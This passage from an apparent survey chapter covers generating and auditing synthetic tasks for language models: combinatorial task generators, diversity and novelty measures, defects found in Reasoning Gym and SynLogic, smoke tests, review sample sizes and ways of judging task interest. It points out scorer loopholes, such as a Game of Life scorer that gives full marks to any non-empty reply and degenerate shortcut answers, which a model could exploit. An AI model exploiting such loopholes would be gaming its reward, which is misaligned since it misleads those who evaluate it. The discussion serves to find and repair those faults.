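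Planning ahead didn't prevent every fault. In the harder of two configurations, 280 of 350 candidate tasks remained after three rounds of repair. The share of tasks on which Claude Opus 4.6 averaged below 0.3 fell from 57% before the repairs to 39% afterwards, so a fair number had looked hard because they were broken. Human inspectors also checked every remaining task. Generation cost roughly $2 to $4 per task, whereas a finished script can produce another ten thousand items for almost nothing.

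### Recombining parts that already work

DiscoGen, which Goldie and colleagues released in March 2026, generates machine learning research problems. A typical task is to design a new loss function (the formula that measures a model's errors during training) for an image classifier. Each research area comes with working code in separate modules, such as the loss function and the optimiser. The generator chooses which modules an AI agent must write and leaves the others in their standard form. It also picks some datasets for development and others for a hidden final test.

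The number of possible tasks in an area with m modules, d datasets and b software variants is

> N = 2 · 3 · b · (2^m − 1) · (3^d − 2^(d+1) + 1)

The 2 counts the starting points (empty modules or a working baseline), and the 3 counts the goals (the best score, the least energy or the least time). Each module is either open or fixed, which gives 2^m combinations, minus the one in which every module is fixed and there is nothing to write. Each dataset goes to development, to the final test or to neither, which gives 3^d combinations. The remaining terms remove those in which development or the final test has no dataset. For greenhouse gas prediction, with two modules, four datasets and one variant, this comes to 6 × 3 × 50, or 900 tasks.

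The 14 areas together yield about 99 billion tasks, but 98% of these belong to a single area, in which several agents learn together. That area has 17 datasets, and each extra dataset nearly triples the number of tasks. The median area has about 60,000. The total is a poor measure of variety because two tasks count as different even if they differ only in whether one dataset is in the hidden test or unused. Goldie and colleagues recommend choosing the area first and then a task within it, which keeps the largest area from dominating the selection.

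Goldie and colleagues also tested whether more tasks help. They had a language model revise an agent's instructions 30 times, learning from 1, 5, 10 or 30 different tasks. They then rated the resulting agents on areas not used in this process, using Elo, the rating system from chess. The ratings were 983, 994, 1000 and 1024. They rose with the number of tasks, but the uncertainty ranges overlap even between 1 task and 30.

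*Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* describes a way to recombine whole generators. If one script outputs the type of data that another takes as input, a program can chain them. For example, a script that sorts a list could feed one that deletes every second number. The program runs each chain and drops those that crash, time out or produce malformed results. It can then give a model the steps in order and ask for every intermediate result, or shuffle the steps and ask for an order that turns the starting input into a stated final result. The scorer runs the proposed order, so any order that produces the stated result gets full marks.

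A 4-billion-parameter model trained on chains from 50 generators averaged 50.8 on benchmarks it hadn't trained on, compared with 50.4 when trained on 300 generators used singly. The difference is small, but the chains needed a sixth as many generators. The gap was wider for a 14-billion-parameter model, which averaged 50.2 with chains and 48.8 with generators used singly.

### Choosing which capabilities to test

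In the methods described so far, a person chose the capability or the research area. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) leaves much of that choice to a program called ACE. ACE used OpenAI's o4-mini to divide mathematics into 10 areas and 78 capabilities, then to write and solve 8,529 problems, about 109 for each capability. The same model checked the solutions in a second pass. When people inspected 180 of the problems, they found that the check had accepted 159 solutions, one of them wrong, and had rejected 14 correct ones.

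Testing a model on a long list of capabilities takes a lot of computation, so ACE can also select which capability to test next. It converts each capability's description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and reduces this to a point on a plane. After a few capabilities have been tested, Gaussian process regression uses their scores to predict the scores at all the other points and estimate how uncertain each prediction is. ACE then tests either the capability with the most uncertain prediction or the one that would most reduce the overall uncertainty.

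Afkanpour and colleagues tried both rules on the scores of o3-mini. They let the program choose from half of the capabilities and checked its predictions on the other half. The two rules reduced prediction error at a similar pace, but the second reduced uncertainty faster. Testing all 78 capabilities is feasible, so the method would be useful mainly for much longer lists.

ACE assumes that a model scores similarly on capabilities with similar descriptions. The tracking scripts show how this could fail. "Follow cards as people swap them" and "follow groups as they change rooms" are similar descriptions, but a model can do the second task by reading only one sentence.

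### Many items, little variety

The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes diversity as broad, non-redundant coverage of tasks, states, tools and wording. A thousand card-swapping items have little diversity, and one item from each of a hundred scripts would have far more.

He and colleagues varied the number of scripts while keeping the total at about 16,000 training items. With 400 scripts and 40 items from each, the trained model scored 75.2% on BIG-Bench Hard. With 100 scripts it scored 69.9%, and with 25 it scored 71.2%. The largest set gave the best result, but 25 scripts did better than 100, so the choice of scripts probably matters as well as the number.

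Asking a language model for more ideas can produce many near-duplicates of earlier ones. Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, asked GPT-5-mini for five exam questions, cleared the conversation and repeated this 200 times. Of the questions in the last 50 batches, 34% were near-duplicates of questions in the first 50. The figure was 8.4% for creative writing prompts and 4% for packaging ideas. Switching to another model may not help much, because different models also tend to produce similar output (*Enhancing Diversity of LLM-Generated Educational Tasks*, 2025).

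To counter this, Lingo and Chhajer stored an embedding of every accepted idea and rejected new ideas that were too similar to a stored one. They also rewrote the prompt before each batch to list recent ideas and point to neglected categories. The near-duplicates disappeared, but this was almost guaranteed, since the filter used the same similarity limit as the measurement. The number of clusters is more informative. Their method produced 17 or 18 clusters of packaging ideas in each of three runs, while plain prompting produced 2, 14 and 17.

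Near-duplicate rates depend heavily on how similarity is measured. For the same set of packaging ideas, the rate was 4% with one embedding model and 0.8% with another.

He and colleagues measured diversity by what the tasks require. They sampled 1,000 tasks, had a language model describe the reasoning each one needs, and grouped similar descriptions into clusters. They then calculated the entropy

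> H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share of tasks in cluster i. If 100 tasks fall evenly into four clusters, H is 2 bits. If 97 fall into one cluster and the other three get one each, H is about 0.24. He and colleagues report that ReSyn came out 8 to 15 points higher than SynLogic, a hand-built collection. Those points can't be bits, because the entropy of 1,000 tasks is always below 10 bits, so only the direction of the difference is easy to interpret.

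Entropy also depends on what one counts. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) describes a pipeline that repeatedly rewrites tasks into harder ones, using five families of rewrites. The entropy across the families stayed between 2.26 and 2.31 bits, close to the maximum of 2.32, so the pipeline used all five about equally often. That alone doesn't show that the resulting tasks differ. In the fifteenth round, 218 of the 363 starting tasks represented in the first round still had descendants, and the later tasks were somewhat more alike.

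Goldie and colleagues checked for redundancy using results instead of descriptions. If two tasks always rank models in the same order, the second adds little to the first. On a fixed set of DiscoGen tasks, the average rank correlation between tasks was about 0.4, which they take as a sign of low redundancy. But they tested only three language models, and with so few, chance alone can change the order from one task to the next.

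## Checking validity: whether the scripted answer is the right one

Computing an answer with code doesn't guarantee that it is right. Sileo and colleagues published an audit of two older collections in August 2026, alongside their own library, Reasoning Core. They confirmed serious defects in 13 of Reasoning Gym's 105 tasks and in nine of SynLogic's generators, counting only defects that occur with the default settings.

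As Sileo and colleagues say, these figures don't rank the libraries by quality. They had corrected their own library repeatedly during development, whereas they examined the other two after release. The audit was neither independent nor blinded, and it covered one version of each library. A task also counts as defective even if the fault spoils only a few of its items, so 13 in 105 isn't an error rate for items. The individual cases are stronger evidence than the totals because anyone can check them against the public code.

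### Where the defects arise

Sometimes the oracle computes the wrong answer. SynLogic's arithmetic generator evaluates repeated powers from left to right, so it would turn 2\*\*3\*\*2 (where \*\* means "to the power of") into 8 squared, or 64. The usual convention is to evaluate the right-hand power first, which gives 2 to the ninth, or 512. Reasoning Gym's syllogism task leaves out one of the rules for a valid argument, so it can label invalid arguments as valid, such as "All cats are mammals, all dogs are mammals, so all dogs are cats".

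An oracle can also be incomplete. In SynLogic's Minesweeper task, the model has to find every hidden cell that must contain a mine. The oracle checks one revealed number at a time and marks mines only when the number of mines still missing equals the number of hidden neighbours. The stored answer can therefore omit mines that can be deduced only by combining two or more numbers. It may then match the answer of a model that stops early rather than one that finds all the mines.

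In other cases the oracle is right but the renderer misprints the problem. Reasoning Gym's task on powers prints negative numbers without brackets. If the script squares −2, it stores 4, but the prompt shows −2^2, which by convention means −4. Its calendar task, which involves counting the business days between two dates, prints the starting year for both. An interval from 28 December 2026 to 6 January 2027 would therefore appear to end on 6 January 2026, before it begins.

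A prompt can also leave out or contradict the hidden state that the script takes its answer from. One SynLogic task describes a collection of objects and then replaces some of them. The prompt gives only the size and material of the new objects, but the script also picks their colours and smells, and the final question may be about these. The only defensible reply is then "unknown", which isn't the answer the scorer checks for.

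SynLogic's futoshiki puzzles have a more severe mismatch. In futoshiki, the player fills a grid so that no number repeats in any row or column, and signs between some neighbouring cells show which one holds the larger number. The generator starts with a correctly filled grid and stores it as the answer. It then adds the signs, but picks each one at random without looking at the numbers on either side. If two neighbouring cells hold 2 and 4, the sign between them should be <, but half the time the script prints >. With the default of four signs, the stored grid satisfies them all with probability

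> (1/2)^4 = 1/16 = 6.25%

In a set of 1,000 puzzles, about 940 would have a stored answer that breaks at least one of the printed clues. Some of these puzzles may have a different solution, and others may have none, like some of the river-crossing puzzles in a much-discussed 2025 test of reasoning models. To fix this, the script only has to compare the two numbers and print the sign that fits.

The mismatch is harder to spot in Reasoning Gym's rectangle-counting task. The script draws rectangles with text characters, asks how many there are and stores the number it drew. Here is a simplified drawing made from two rectangles:

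```
#######...
#.....#...
#..#######
#..#..#..#
#######..#
...#.....#
...#######
```

The stored answer would be 2. But the borders cross, and the overlap forms a third rectangle, four characters wide and three high. A model that answers 3 describes the picture correctly but gets no marks.

Some items have several correct answers, like a Sudoku with too few clues. In one Reasoning Gym task, the model must give an input to a program, but the scorer never runs the program on that input, so it rejects every correct answer except the stored one. Sileo and colleagues found six Reasoning Gym tasks of roughly this kind and left them out of the 13 because a more general scorer could accept the other answers. That seems reasonable for judging the puzzles themselves, but the library's current scorers still reject correct replies to these tasks. Including them would raise the count to 19.

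Taking answers from real records doesn't ensure that a question has only one answer. In *Firefly*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model call nearly 1,000 real online tools, such as weather and search services, and then write questions about the recorded results. Each stored answer was therefore returned by a real tool, but a judge model still removed about half of the candidate tasks. It checked for realism and difficulty as well as for exactly one correct answer, so the share of invalid questions was probably well below half.

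Finally, the scorer itself can be defective. One Reasoning Gym task asks whether a pattern in the Game of Life will come to a halt, and the stored answer is the word "True" or "False". The scorer converts both the reply and the stored answer into Python's truth values before comparing them. Python treats any non-empty text as true, including the word "False", so any non-empty reply gets full marks. A model could score 100% on this task without reading the question, and in training it would be rewarded for wrong answers as much as for right ones.

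Other scorers check only part of what the prompt asks for. In Reasoning Gym's "boxnet" task, several agents have to move boxes efficiently without conflicting with one another. The scorer skips invalid moves and ignores both efficiency and conflicts between simultaneous moves. It bases the score on the share of boxes that the remaining moves clear away. A scorer can also be too strict. In the library's Go puzzles, the generator plants a capturing move, adds a stray stone, and checks only that the planted move is still legal. The scorer accepts only that move, even if the stray stone has made a bigger capture possible elsewhere or stopped the planted move from capturing anything.

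### What automatic checks can catch

The easiest check to run is a smoke test, a quick test that a program works at all. Every generator in Reasoning Core has one. It checks that prompts aren't empty, that the stored answer gets full marks, and that blank or garbled replies don't crash the scorer. It also submits unrelated answers and reports a fault if the scorer accepts all of them, which would have exposed the fault in the Game of Life scorer.

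A smoke test can't catch the wrong powers or the invalid syllogisms, because it treats the stored answer as correct. Sileo and colleagues say their tests cover only the basic connection between generator and scorer. The tests don't establish that an answer is right or that it is the only right one.

For tasks in which an agent changes files or settings, developers can also test the beginning and the end. Tencent's Hy Frontier Team (2026), in *UI-Mate*, trained agents to operate a computer's screen, and required every reinforcement learning task to satisfy

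> R(E₀) = 0 and R(E\*) = 1

Here R is the scorer, E₀ is the state of the computer before the agent acts, and E\* is its state after a reference solution. Suppose the task is to rename draft.txt to final.txt, and the scorer checks whether final.txt exists. If the folder already contains final.txt, an agent could pass by doing nothing, so the first condition rejects the task. The second condition rejects the task if the scorer checks the wrong folder, because the reference solution then fails.

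The reference solution also has to work under the conditions the model will face. *SKT* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generates tasks that require an agent to follow written instructions for a particular kind of work. Each reference solution must earn full marks in a clean workspace that contains only the task's input files. In any other workspace, a solution might pass only because of a file left over from writing the task.

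These rules test the scorer on very few outcomes. In the renaming example, an agent could create an empty file called final.txt and pass. The Game of Life scorer also satisfies both conditions, since a blank reply fails and the stored answer passes. The reference solution and the scorer can also share a mistake. In a Reasoning Gym task on integrals, the software sometimes fails to solve the integral and stores the unsolved expression as the answer. The scorer checks an answer by differentiating it, and differentiating an unsolved integral gives back the original function, so the unsolved expression passes.

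*UI-Mate* describes two further tests that address part of this problem. One changes a successful result into a plausible but wrong one, such as the empty final.txt, which the scorer must reject. The other constructs a different but legitimate result, which the scorer must accept. The tests check whether a scorer is too lenient or too strict, but only on the cases that a person or model came up with.

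Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, measured how many defects rule-based checks miss. They used a language model to generate websites, such as shops and banks, for training web agents, and labelled 1,286 defects by hand in 80 of the unrepaired sites. The checks looked for faults such as broken links and invalid database fields. Of the defects the checks reported, 96% were real, but the checks found only 39% of the labelled defects.

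A task can look fine and still be impossible. In one of the generated shops, the task was to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. The mouse was listed at $24.99 in the product list and $34.99 on its own page. The "Add to cart" button changed the page without putting anything in the cart, and no button could place the order.

### Using disagreement to find errors

Sileo and colleagues used language models in two ways to find errors in the answers. GPT-5.5, and later GPT-5.6, read the source code, sample prompts, stored answers and scorers. Separately, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, answered sampled items at the two lowest difficulty levels. Whenever it got less than full marks, a larger model and then a person examined the case.

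Easy items help check the answer key because the model should usually get them right, so a low score is a reason to suspect the key. On hard items, the model's own mistakes would make faulty keys hard to spot. But easy items may never reveal a defect that appears only in larger problems.

Looking for disagreement also won't reveal a scorer that is too generous. The Game of Life task gives full marks to every non-empty reply, so this method would never flag any of them. Finding that defect requires reading the code or submitting deliberately wrong replies.

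A model and a script can also make the same mistake. One SynLogic generator builds logical expressions out of everyday facts, and its list of true facts includes the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from space, which is false for the naked eye. A model that had learned the same misconception would match the answer key, so the comparison would not reveal the error. Using several models helps only if they don't all share the misconception.

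Sileo and colleagues reproduced each confirmed failure by hand and reduced it to a minimal example, and never treated a model's judgement as the truth. This step removes false alarms, but it can't find a defect that both the models and the people missed. They repeated the process on their own library until it turned up no further serious defects, although defects could remain that it couldn't find.

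They then turned the confirmed failures into regression tests, which rerun known problem cases whenever the code changes. For the futoshiki puzzles, such a test could generate a few hundred grids and check every sign against the numbers beside it. Regression tests help keep known bugs from returning but aren't designed to find new ones.

Such tests are necessary because a repair can break something that worked. When Zhang and colleagues used a single language model to find defects in their websites, 8.9% of the repairs changed something that wasn't broken. With their full method, in which several specialised checkers confirm one another's reports, the figure was 2.7%. Tan and colleagues restart their checks from the beginning after every repair, including those the task has already passed.

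### What people found when they checked

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, had people read the scoring code. They used language models to generate research tasks that require many web searches. Each task came with a tree of marking criteria, and the tasks with checkable answers also had a Python script to apply them. Automatic filters removed about two-thirds of these tasks:

| Stage | Tasks left |
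|---|---|
| First generation | 17,000 |
| After refining the criteria | 8,737 |
| After checking the trees of criteria | 6,230 |
| After removing tasks with faulty scripts | 5,934 |

Four graduate students in computer science then reviewed the scripts for a sample of 50 tasks, comparing each one with the task and its criteria. Two scripts didn't run properly, and six applied the criteria wrongly. Some added requirements that the task didn't mention. Others accepted a claim based on the answer's wording, without verifying it, or failed to reject an answer that cited no web pages. Six in 50 is 12%, but with a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be from about 5% to 24%.

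A later review gave better results. Ten annotators examined 100 tasks from the data used for supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate good solutions. They judged that 97% of the scripts correctly implemented the task and its criteria. Reviewing a single task could take over an hour, because it could have more than 100 criteria and 2,000 lines of code.

Xie and colleagues attribute the improvement to a filter applied between the two reviews. The supervised data included a task only if a teacher model had earned full marks on it, which probably removed many scripts that reject correct answers. But the 864 tasks that the teacher never completed went into a set for reinforcement learning, which the review of 100 tasks didn't cover. Some of those tasks were presumably just hard, but any with scripts that no correct answer could satisfy would also have ended up there.

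Xie and colleagues also compared 110 of the scripts' verdicts with human verdicts, and 108 matched. In the other two, the script had accepted a wrong answer.

*CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) had people answer the items rather than read the code. The benchmark tests whether a model understands what a sentence pattern implies. After "The nurse bought the teacher a gift", for example, the model should find "The one who received the gift is the teacher" more plausible than the same sentence ending in "the nurse". GPT-5 filled in the sentence templates, and fixed templates supplied the two continuations.

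Oba and Sugawara recruited 168 native English speakers online and kept only those who passed three attention checks. Each participant answered 16 items, and three people answered each of the 896 items. The majority chose the stored answer on 96.65% of the items.

One of the nine sentence patterns fell far below this average. The majority matched the stored answer on only 67.86% of its items, compared with more than 97% for each of the other eight patterns. The pattern includes sentences such as "She kicked at the ball", which leaves open whether she hit it. It had just 56 items but accounted for 18 of the 30 mismatches in the whole study. Since there were only two choices, three people guessing at random would produce a matching majority half the time, so 68% is weak support for the answer key. All three people agreed on only 45% of these items.

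The study identifies stored answers for a reviewer to check, but it can't show whether those answers are wrong, the sentences are unclear or the participants misread the question.

A reviewer can check a task on a website by trying to carry it out. Zhang and colleagues first used a search program that tried sequences of actions, and they counted a task as feasible if one of the sequences reached the goal. By this measure, their repairs raised the share of feasible tasks from 48.6% to 94.8%. But the same search had guided the repairs, so the websites might have improved only in ways that suited the program.

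They therefore wrote a second search program, which was not used in the repairs, and ran it on 720 tasks from 120 websites. They also tried 240 of the tasks by hand. The second program found 92.9% of the repaired tasks feasible, and the manual check found 91.7%. The false-feasible rate is the share of tasks that the original search marked feasible but both other checks found impossible. It was 12.4% for the unrepaired websites and 2.3% for the repaired ones.

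This is good evidence that most of the improvement was real, although the people who carried out the tasks had also built the system. The false-feasible rate could be an underestimate, because a task counts only if both of the other checks reject it. A feasible task can also have an unsound scorer, since a scorer that accepts everything would make every task look feasible.

### How many items to review

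If a share p of a script's items is defective, and a reviewer picks n items at random, the chance of seeing no defective item is

> (1 − p)^n

If 5% of items are defective, a review of 20 sampled items has a 0.95^20, or about 36%, chance of finding nothing wrong. The table gives this probability for other cases.

| Share of items with a defect | 20 items reviewed | 60 items | 300 items |
|---|---|---|---|
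| 10% | 12% | 0.2% | Below 0.1% |
| 5% | 36% | 5% | Below 0.1% |
| 1% | 82% | 55% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 94% | 74% |

The formula also works in the other direction. Suppose a reviewer finds no errors in n items and wants to know how high the defect rate could still be. A common convention is to take the rate at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

> (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

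The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A reviewer who checks 20 items and finds no errors can rule out only defect rates above roughly 15%, with 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 1%, the reviewer would need to check about 300 items without finding an error.

These figures assume the reviewer notices every defect. If the reviewer notices each one with probability d, the chance of finding nothing rises to (1 − pd)^n. With 5% of items defective and a reviewer who catches 60% of the defects, a 20-item review would find none 54% of the time. This matters for tasks like the one with overlapping rectangles, where a quick look may seem to confirm a wrong stored answer. A reviewer who solves each item before seeing the stored answer is less likely to be influenced by it.

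A large total sample can also hide how little each script has been checked. Suppose a reviewer examines ten items from each of 100 scripts and finds no errors in any of the 1,000. The average defect rate across the collection is then probably below 0.3%. But for any single script, a clean sample of ten is compatible with about a quarter of its items being wrong. Someone who plans to report a separate score for each task family needs a large enough sample from each.

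### Reading the script as well as its output

Hand-written benchmarks also have plenty of errors, but a single bug in a generator can spoil a whole task family, so a reviewer of generated items has to look for the cause of each error. If ten futoshiki puzzles have contradictory clues, one bug probably caused all ten, and deleting them would not stop the script from producing more.

Sampling works well for common faults. The futoshiki bug spoils 15 of every 16 puzzles, so a reviewer who compared a single stored grid with its clues would very likely have found it. That the bug remained suggests nobody had made that comparison or acted on the result.

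Other bugs appear only in rare branches, the parts of a script that run under particular conditions. The calendar error requires an interval that crosses into a new year. Another Reasoning Gym task, which calculates the time between two dates, goes wrong when the date format puts the weekday in brackets, because the script discards everything after the opening bracket, including the time of day. If a branch runs in 1% of items, a sample of 20 has only an 18% chance of including it, whereas someone reading the code would see the branch however rarely it runs.

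A reviewer can also combine the two methods. Standard programming tools can list the lines of code that never ran while the script produced a sample. The reviewer can then choose settings that make those lines run and inspect the resulting items. For the calendar task, this would mean requesting some intervals that begin in late December.

Reading the code can also miss errors. For the default board of SynLogic's star-placement puzzle, the script returns a fixed solution in which two stars touch diagonally, which the rules forbid. A reader could miss this because the script includes a function that checks solutions against the rules, but the script returns the fixed solution before reaching that check. In the rectangle task, counting the rectangles as the script draws them looks sensible in the code, and the extra rectangle is visible only in the finished picture.

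## Reviewing interest: whether a valid task is worth running

A script that generates sums of two random two-digit numbers would pass every check for correctness. It could produce 8,100 different questions, such as "What is 28 + 13?", each with one right answer that is trivial to mark. But every leading model gets such sums right, so nobody would learn anything from the score. *A Matter of Interest* (2025), which compares how people and 12 language models rate how interesting maths problems are, used this question as a control and excluded participants who rated it above 90 for interest.

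### What "interesting" can mean

Reviewers who call a task interesting may mean at least five different things:

| Meaning | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The task isolates a skill someone cares about | Keeping track of which bin holds which part, for a model that manages a stockroom | Ask who would act on the score |
| Existing tests don't predict the result | The best model on card swaps is the worst on the lamps | Compare the ranking of models with their ranking on other tests |
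| It separates models | Two models that tie elsewhere score 90% and 40% | Run several models |
| It is new | No existing test has models infer the rules of an invented card game | Look up the most similar existing tasks |
| A failure would be surprising | A model that solves hard logic puzzles gets a short sum wrong | Ask for predictions before the run |

The addition script arguably has the first property, since people care about arithmetic, but it has none of the others. Counting the vowels in every third word of a shuffled recipe is probably a new task, but it is hard to say who would need the result.

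Surprise depends on what reviewers expect, so it can change from year to year. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) reports that GPT-4o answered 10 instead of 12 when asked to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4. The same model solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues. A reviewer who had seen the arithmetic question without the model's answer would probably have rejected it as too easy.

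### What people said when asked

Lu and colleagues had one model, the "scientist", invent tasks for another, the "subject". In their main experiment, GPT-4o was both. The scientist kept a proposed task only if it judged the task "interestingly new" compared with the most similar ones it had already kept. After 5,000 rounds, it had kept 1,330 tasks.

They then recruited people online who had experience with language models, paid them 25 cents per task and gave them up to two minutes for each. The raters answered four questions:

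1. Do the instructions make sense and fit the skill they are meant to measure?
2. How difficult is the task?
3. Did the model complete it successfully?
4. Did the success or failure surprise you?

The survey's description doesn't include the number of raters. The survey cost $329.25 including fees, so it can't have collected more than about 1,300 paid ratings.

The raters considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The main results also cover difficulty and success, but they omit surprise, and only the surprise question, out of four, measured interest. The survey is therefore much stronger evidence that the tasks make sense than that they reveal surprising abilities.

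The survey also compared the raters' verdicts on the answers with those of the automatic scoring, which used either a program or a GPT-4o judge:

| | Automatic scoring: correct | Automatic scoring: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **People: correct** | 72.2% | 6.4% |
| **People: incorrect** | 17.0% | 4.5% |

Lu and colleagues describe the agreement between automatic scoring and people as high and give an F1 score of 0.86. (F1 combines the share of the scorer's accepted answers that people also accepted with the share of people's accepted answers that the scorer also accepted.) But the scorer and people agreed on only 76.7% of answers. A scorer that accepted every answer would have agreed with people 78.6% of the time and had an F1 of 0.88. The automatic scoring rejected only about a fifth of the answers that people called wrong, which matters because a search for surprising failures depends on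 recognising failures. Some of these answers may have been correct and misjudged by the raters, since two minutes is short for a hard task.

The task behind one of the paper's "surprising" successes also seems to be invalid. It describes a solid from three sides. The front view is a square with 4-unit sides, topped by a triangle 3 units high, for a total height of 7 units. The side view is only 5 units tall, including the triangle. No solid seems to fit both views. GPT-4o answered that the solid was a pyramid with its tip 3 units above the base and a total height of 5, and this counted as surprisingly good spatial reasoning. Reviewers should therefore check that a task is valid before they discuss whether it is interesting.

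Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, asked about novelty and creativity more directly. Their system, AC/DC, repeatedly merges small language models into new ones while a larger model writes new tasks for them. Three expert reviewers rated 45 of these tasks and 49 from existing benchmarks, without knowing which were which. They saw each task alongside the three most similar benchmark tasks.

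| Reviewers' judgement | AC/DC tasks | Benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 97.8% | – |
| Unlike existing benchmarks | 68.9% | 10.2% |
| Creative | 37.8% | 6.1% |

The reviewers' guidelines were to judge the task's definition and not its implementation, so the 97.8% doesn't show that the scorers work. The comparison with benchmark tasks is more useful because it suggests that the reviewers could tell new tasks from familiar ones, although seeing similar benchmark tasks on the same page presumably made this easier.

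The creativity ratings varied much more by reviewer. One reviewer called 21.4% of the AC/DC tasks creative and another 69.2%. These percentages fit 3 of 14 tasks and 9 of 13, which leaves 5 of 18 for the third reviewer. So the reviewers apparently rated different tasks, and part of the spread could come from which tasks each was given. Dai and colleagues report a p-value of 0.02, meaning that a spread this large would occur about 2% of the time if all three reviewers had the same underlying rate of calling tasks creative.

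This is a serious problem for someone relying on a single reviewer. If those two reviewers kept the same acceptance rates on a shared set of 100 tasks, one would accept about 21 and the other about 69. They would disagree on at least 48 tasks, even if the more lenient reviewer accepted every task the stricter one did.

The guidelines may have added to the spread. They define a creative task as one that is novel, combines ideas in unexpected ways, requires non-trivial reasoning or would be engaging to solve, among other criteria. Reviewers give a single yes or no, and two careful reviewers could weight the criteria differently. None of the criteria covers what the result would show about a model.

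Dai and colleagues say the reviewers agreed strongly on whether tasks were correct and whether they were unlike benchmarks, because the differences between reviewers were not statistically significant. But that test only compares how often each reviewer said yes. Two reviewers could each say yes to half the tasks and disagree about every one. Measuring agreement requires at least two people to rate the same tasks.

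### Automatic substitutes for a reviewer

Since people are slow and disagree, several projects use a number or a model's opinion instead.

**Distance from existing questions.** Garg, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSynth*, measure the novelty of a set of programming problems without running any models on it. They convert each problem into an embedding and compare the distribution of the new set, q, with that of an older set, p:

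> Novelty = ∫ q(x) log (q(x) / p(x)) dx

Novelty here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new problem set from the old one, which is large when many of the new problems are of kinds that are rare in the old set. For example, suppose 90% of the old problems are about text and 10% about graphs, and the new set has half of each. If problems are classified only by these two topics, the novelty is 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.1), or about 0.74 bits. It would be zero if both sets had the same mix. For diversity they use entropy, as He and colleagues did.

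These measures take little compute, but they reflect a problem's topic and wording, not whether it makes sense. Garg and colleagues describe as interesting and novel a question that a model made by combining two older ones. The function must rotate a list by a given number of steps while "ensuring" that no three neighbouring numbers add up to more than a limit. But the number of steps already determines the rotated list, so the function cannot ensure this. The question would have to specify what the function should do when a sum exceeds the limit.

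Selecting for distance also made the problems easier. In one version of the pipeline, a model wrote three variants of each problem and kept the two least similar to the existing ones. This made the set more diverse, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 64.75% to 74.74%. Garg and colleagues explain that the model writing the problems struggled to make them hard unless they stayed close to the originals.

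**Unexpected rankings.** *AutoBencher* (2024) counts a test as novel if it ranks models differently from existing tests, much like the redundancy check by Goldie and colleagues. Its generated tests had a 27% lower rank correlation with existing tests than human-made ones did and were 22% more difficult, but they increased the accuracy gaps between models by only 1% on average. A broken test can also look novel and difficult. If its stored answers were random, its ranking would be nearly unrelated to any other and every model would score badly. *AutoBencher* also had people check the questions for correctness and salience (roughly, whether the subject matters).

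*Automating Benchmark Design* (Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025) describes BeTaL, a system that adjusts a generator's difficulty settings to bring a chosen model's pass rate close to a target. A second model, the "designer", proposes settings, the generator produces a small batch of items, and the chosen model attempts them. The designer then uses the score to propose new settings, and the process runs for ten rounds. The paper tested BeTaL on o4-mini with target pass rates of 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. With GPT-5 as the designer, o4-mini's pass rate on the final tests differed from the target by an average of 5.3 percentage points on a spatial task, 9.0 on an arithmetic task and 13.2 on an airline customer-service task.

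This is a good way to avoid tests that are far too easy or far too hard. But a pass rate of 50% can have many causes. In the spatial task, the model tracks particles on a board up to 100 squares wide, with up to 15 of each type of move. A designer could reach 50% with a subtle combination of rotations or with a long list of dull ones, and BeTaL would rate the two equally.

The arithmetic task also has a loophole. The model must find operations that turn one number into another, and each subtraction or division uses the same number twice. If the target is 0, the model can reach it in one step by subtracting the starting number from itself, even if the generator used ten steps. Dsouza and colleagues report several such degenerate solutions, and the task missed its intended difficulty most when they wanted it to be hard. The settings are also tuned to one model, so the "hard" version may be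 only moderately difficult for a stronger one.

*OMNI* (2023) argues that "interesting" and "worthwhile" are hard to define, let alone quantify, and uses a language model's judgement instead. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, apply this to tasks for simulated robots. In their example, a robot could learn endless versions of kicking a ball into a goal from slightly different positions, but hardly anyone would want them all. A language model proposes a task and writes the code for it. A model then compares the task with the most similar ones in an archive and discards it if it isn't novel, surprising, diverse or worthwhile.

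Such a judge can consider several meanings of interest at once, which is hard to do with a formula. But its idea of interest comes from internet text, so it may prefer tasks that sound impressive. The choice of model also matters. When Lu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the scientist, the number of "interestingly new" tasks after 5,000 rounds rose from 1,330 to 2,873. Many covered more exotic topics, such as quantum-inspired biology. Both systems also judge novelty against their own archive, so an ordinary Sudoku would count as new the first time it appeared, although people have tested models on Sudokus for years.

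### How selection can bias a comparison

A task is not necessarily interesting because a leading model fails it. Suppose models A and B each answer 700 of 1,000 items correctly, and a developer keeps only the 300 that A got wrong. A now scores 0%. B scores about 70% if the two models' mistakes are unrelated, but 0% if they fail the same items. The gap on the selected items therefore depends on how much their mistakes overlap, even though the models did equally well on the full set.

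The developer can generate new items from fresh seeds, which removes the part of the gap that came from bad luck on particular items. New items don't help if the developer selected whole task families because A was weak at them. A fairer method is to select tasks using models that won't be part of the comparison, or at least to publish the scores on all candidate tasks alongside the scores on the selected ones.

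Selecting tasks that a model can solve has the opposite effect. In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025), six models wrote multiple-choice questions for one another about what a piece of code would print, and running the code gave the right answer. Gould and colleagues then kept a question only if the model that wrote it could usually answer it. Four of the models did better, relative to the others, on their own questions than on any other model's, a fifth came close, and the sixth had no questions left.

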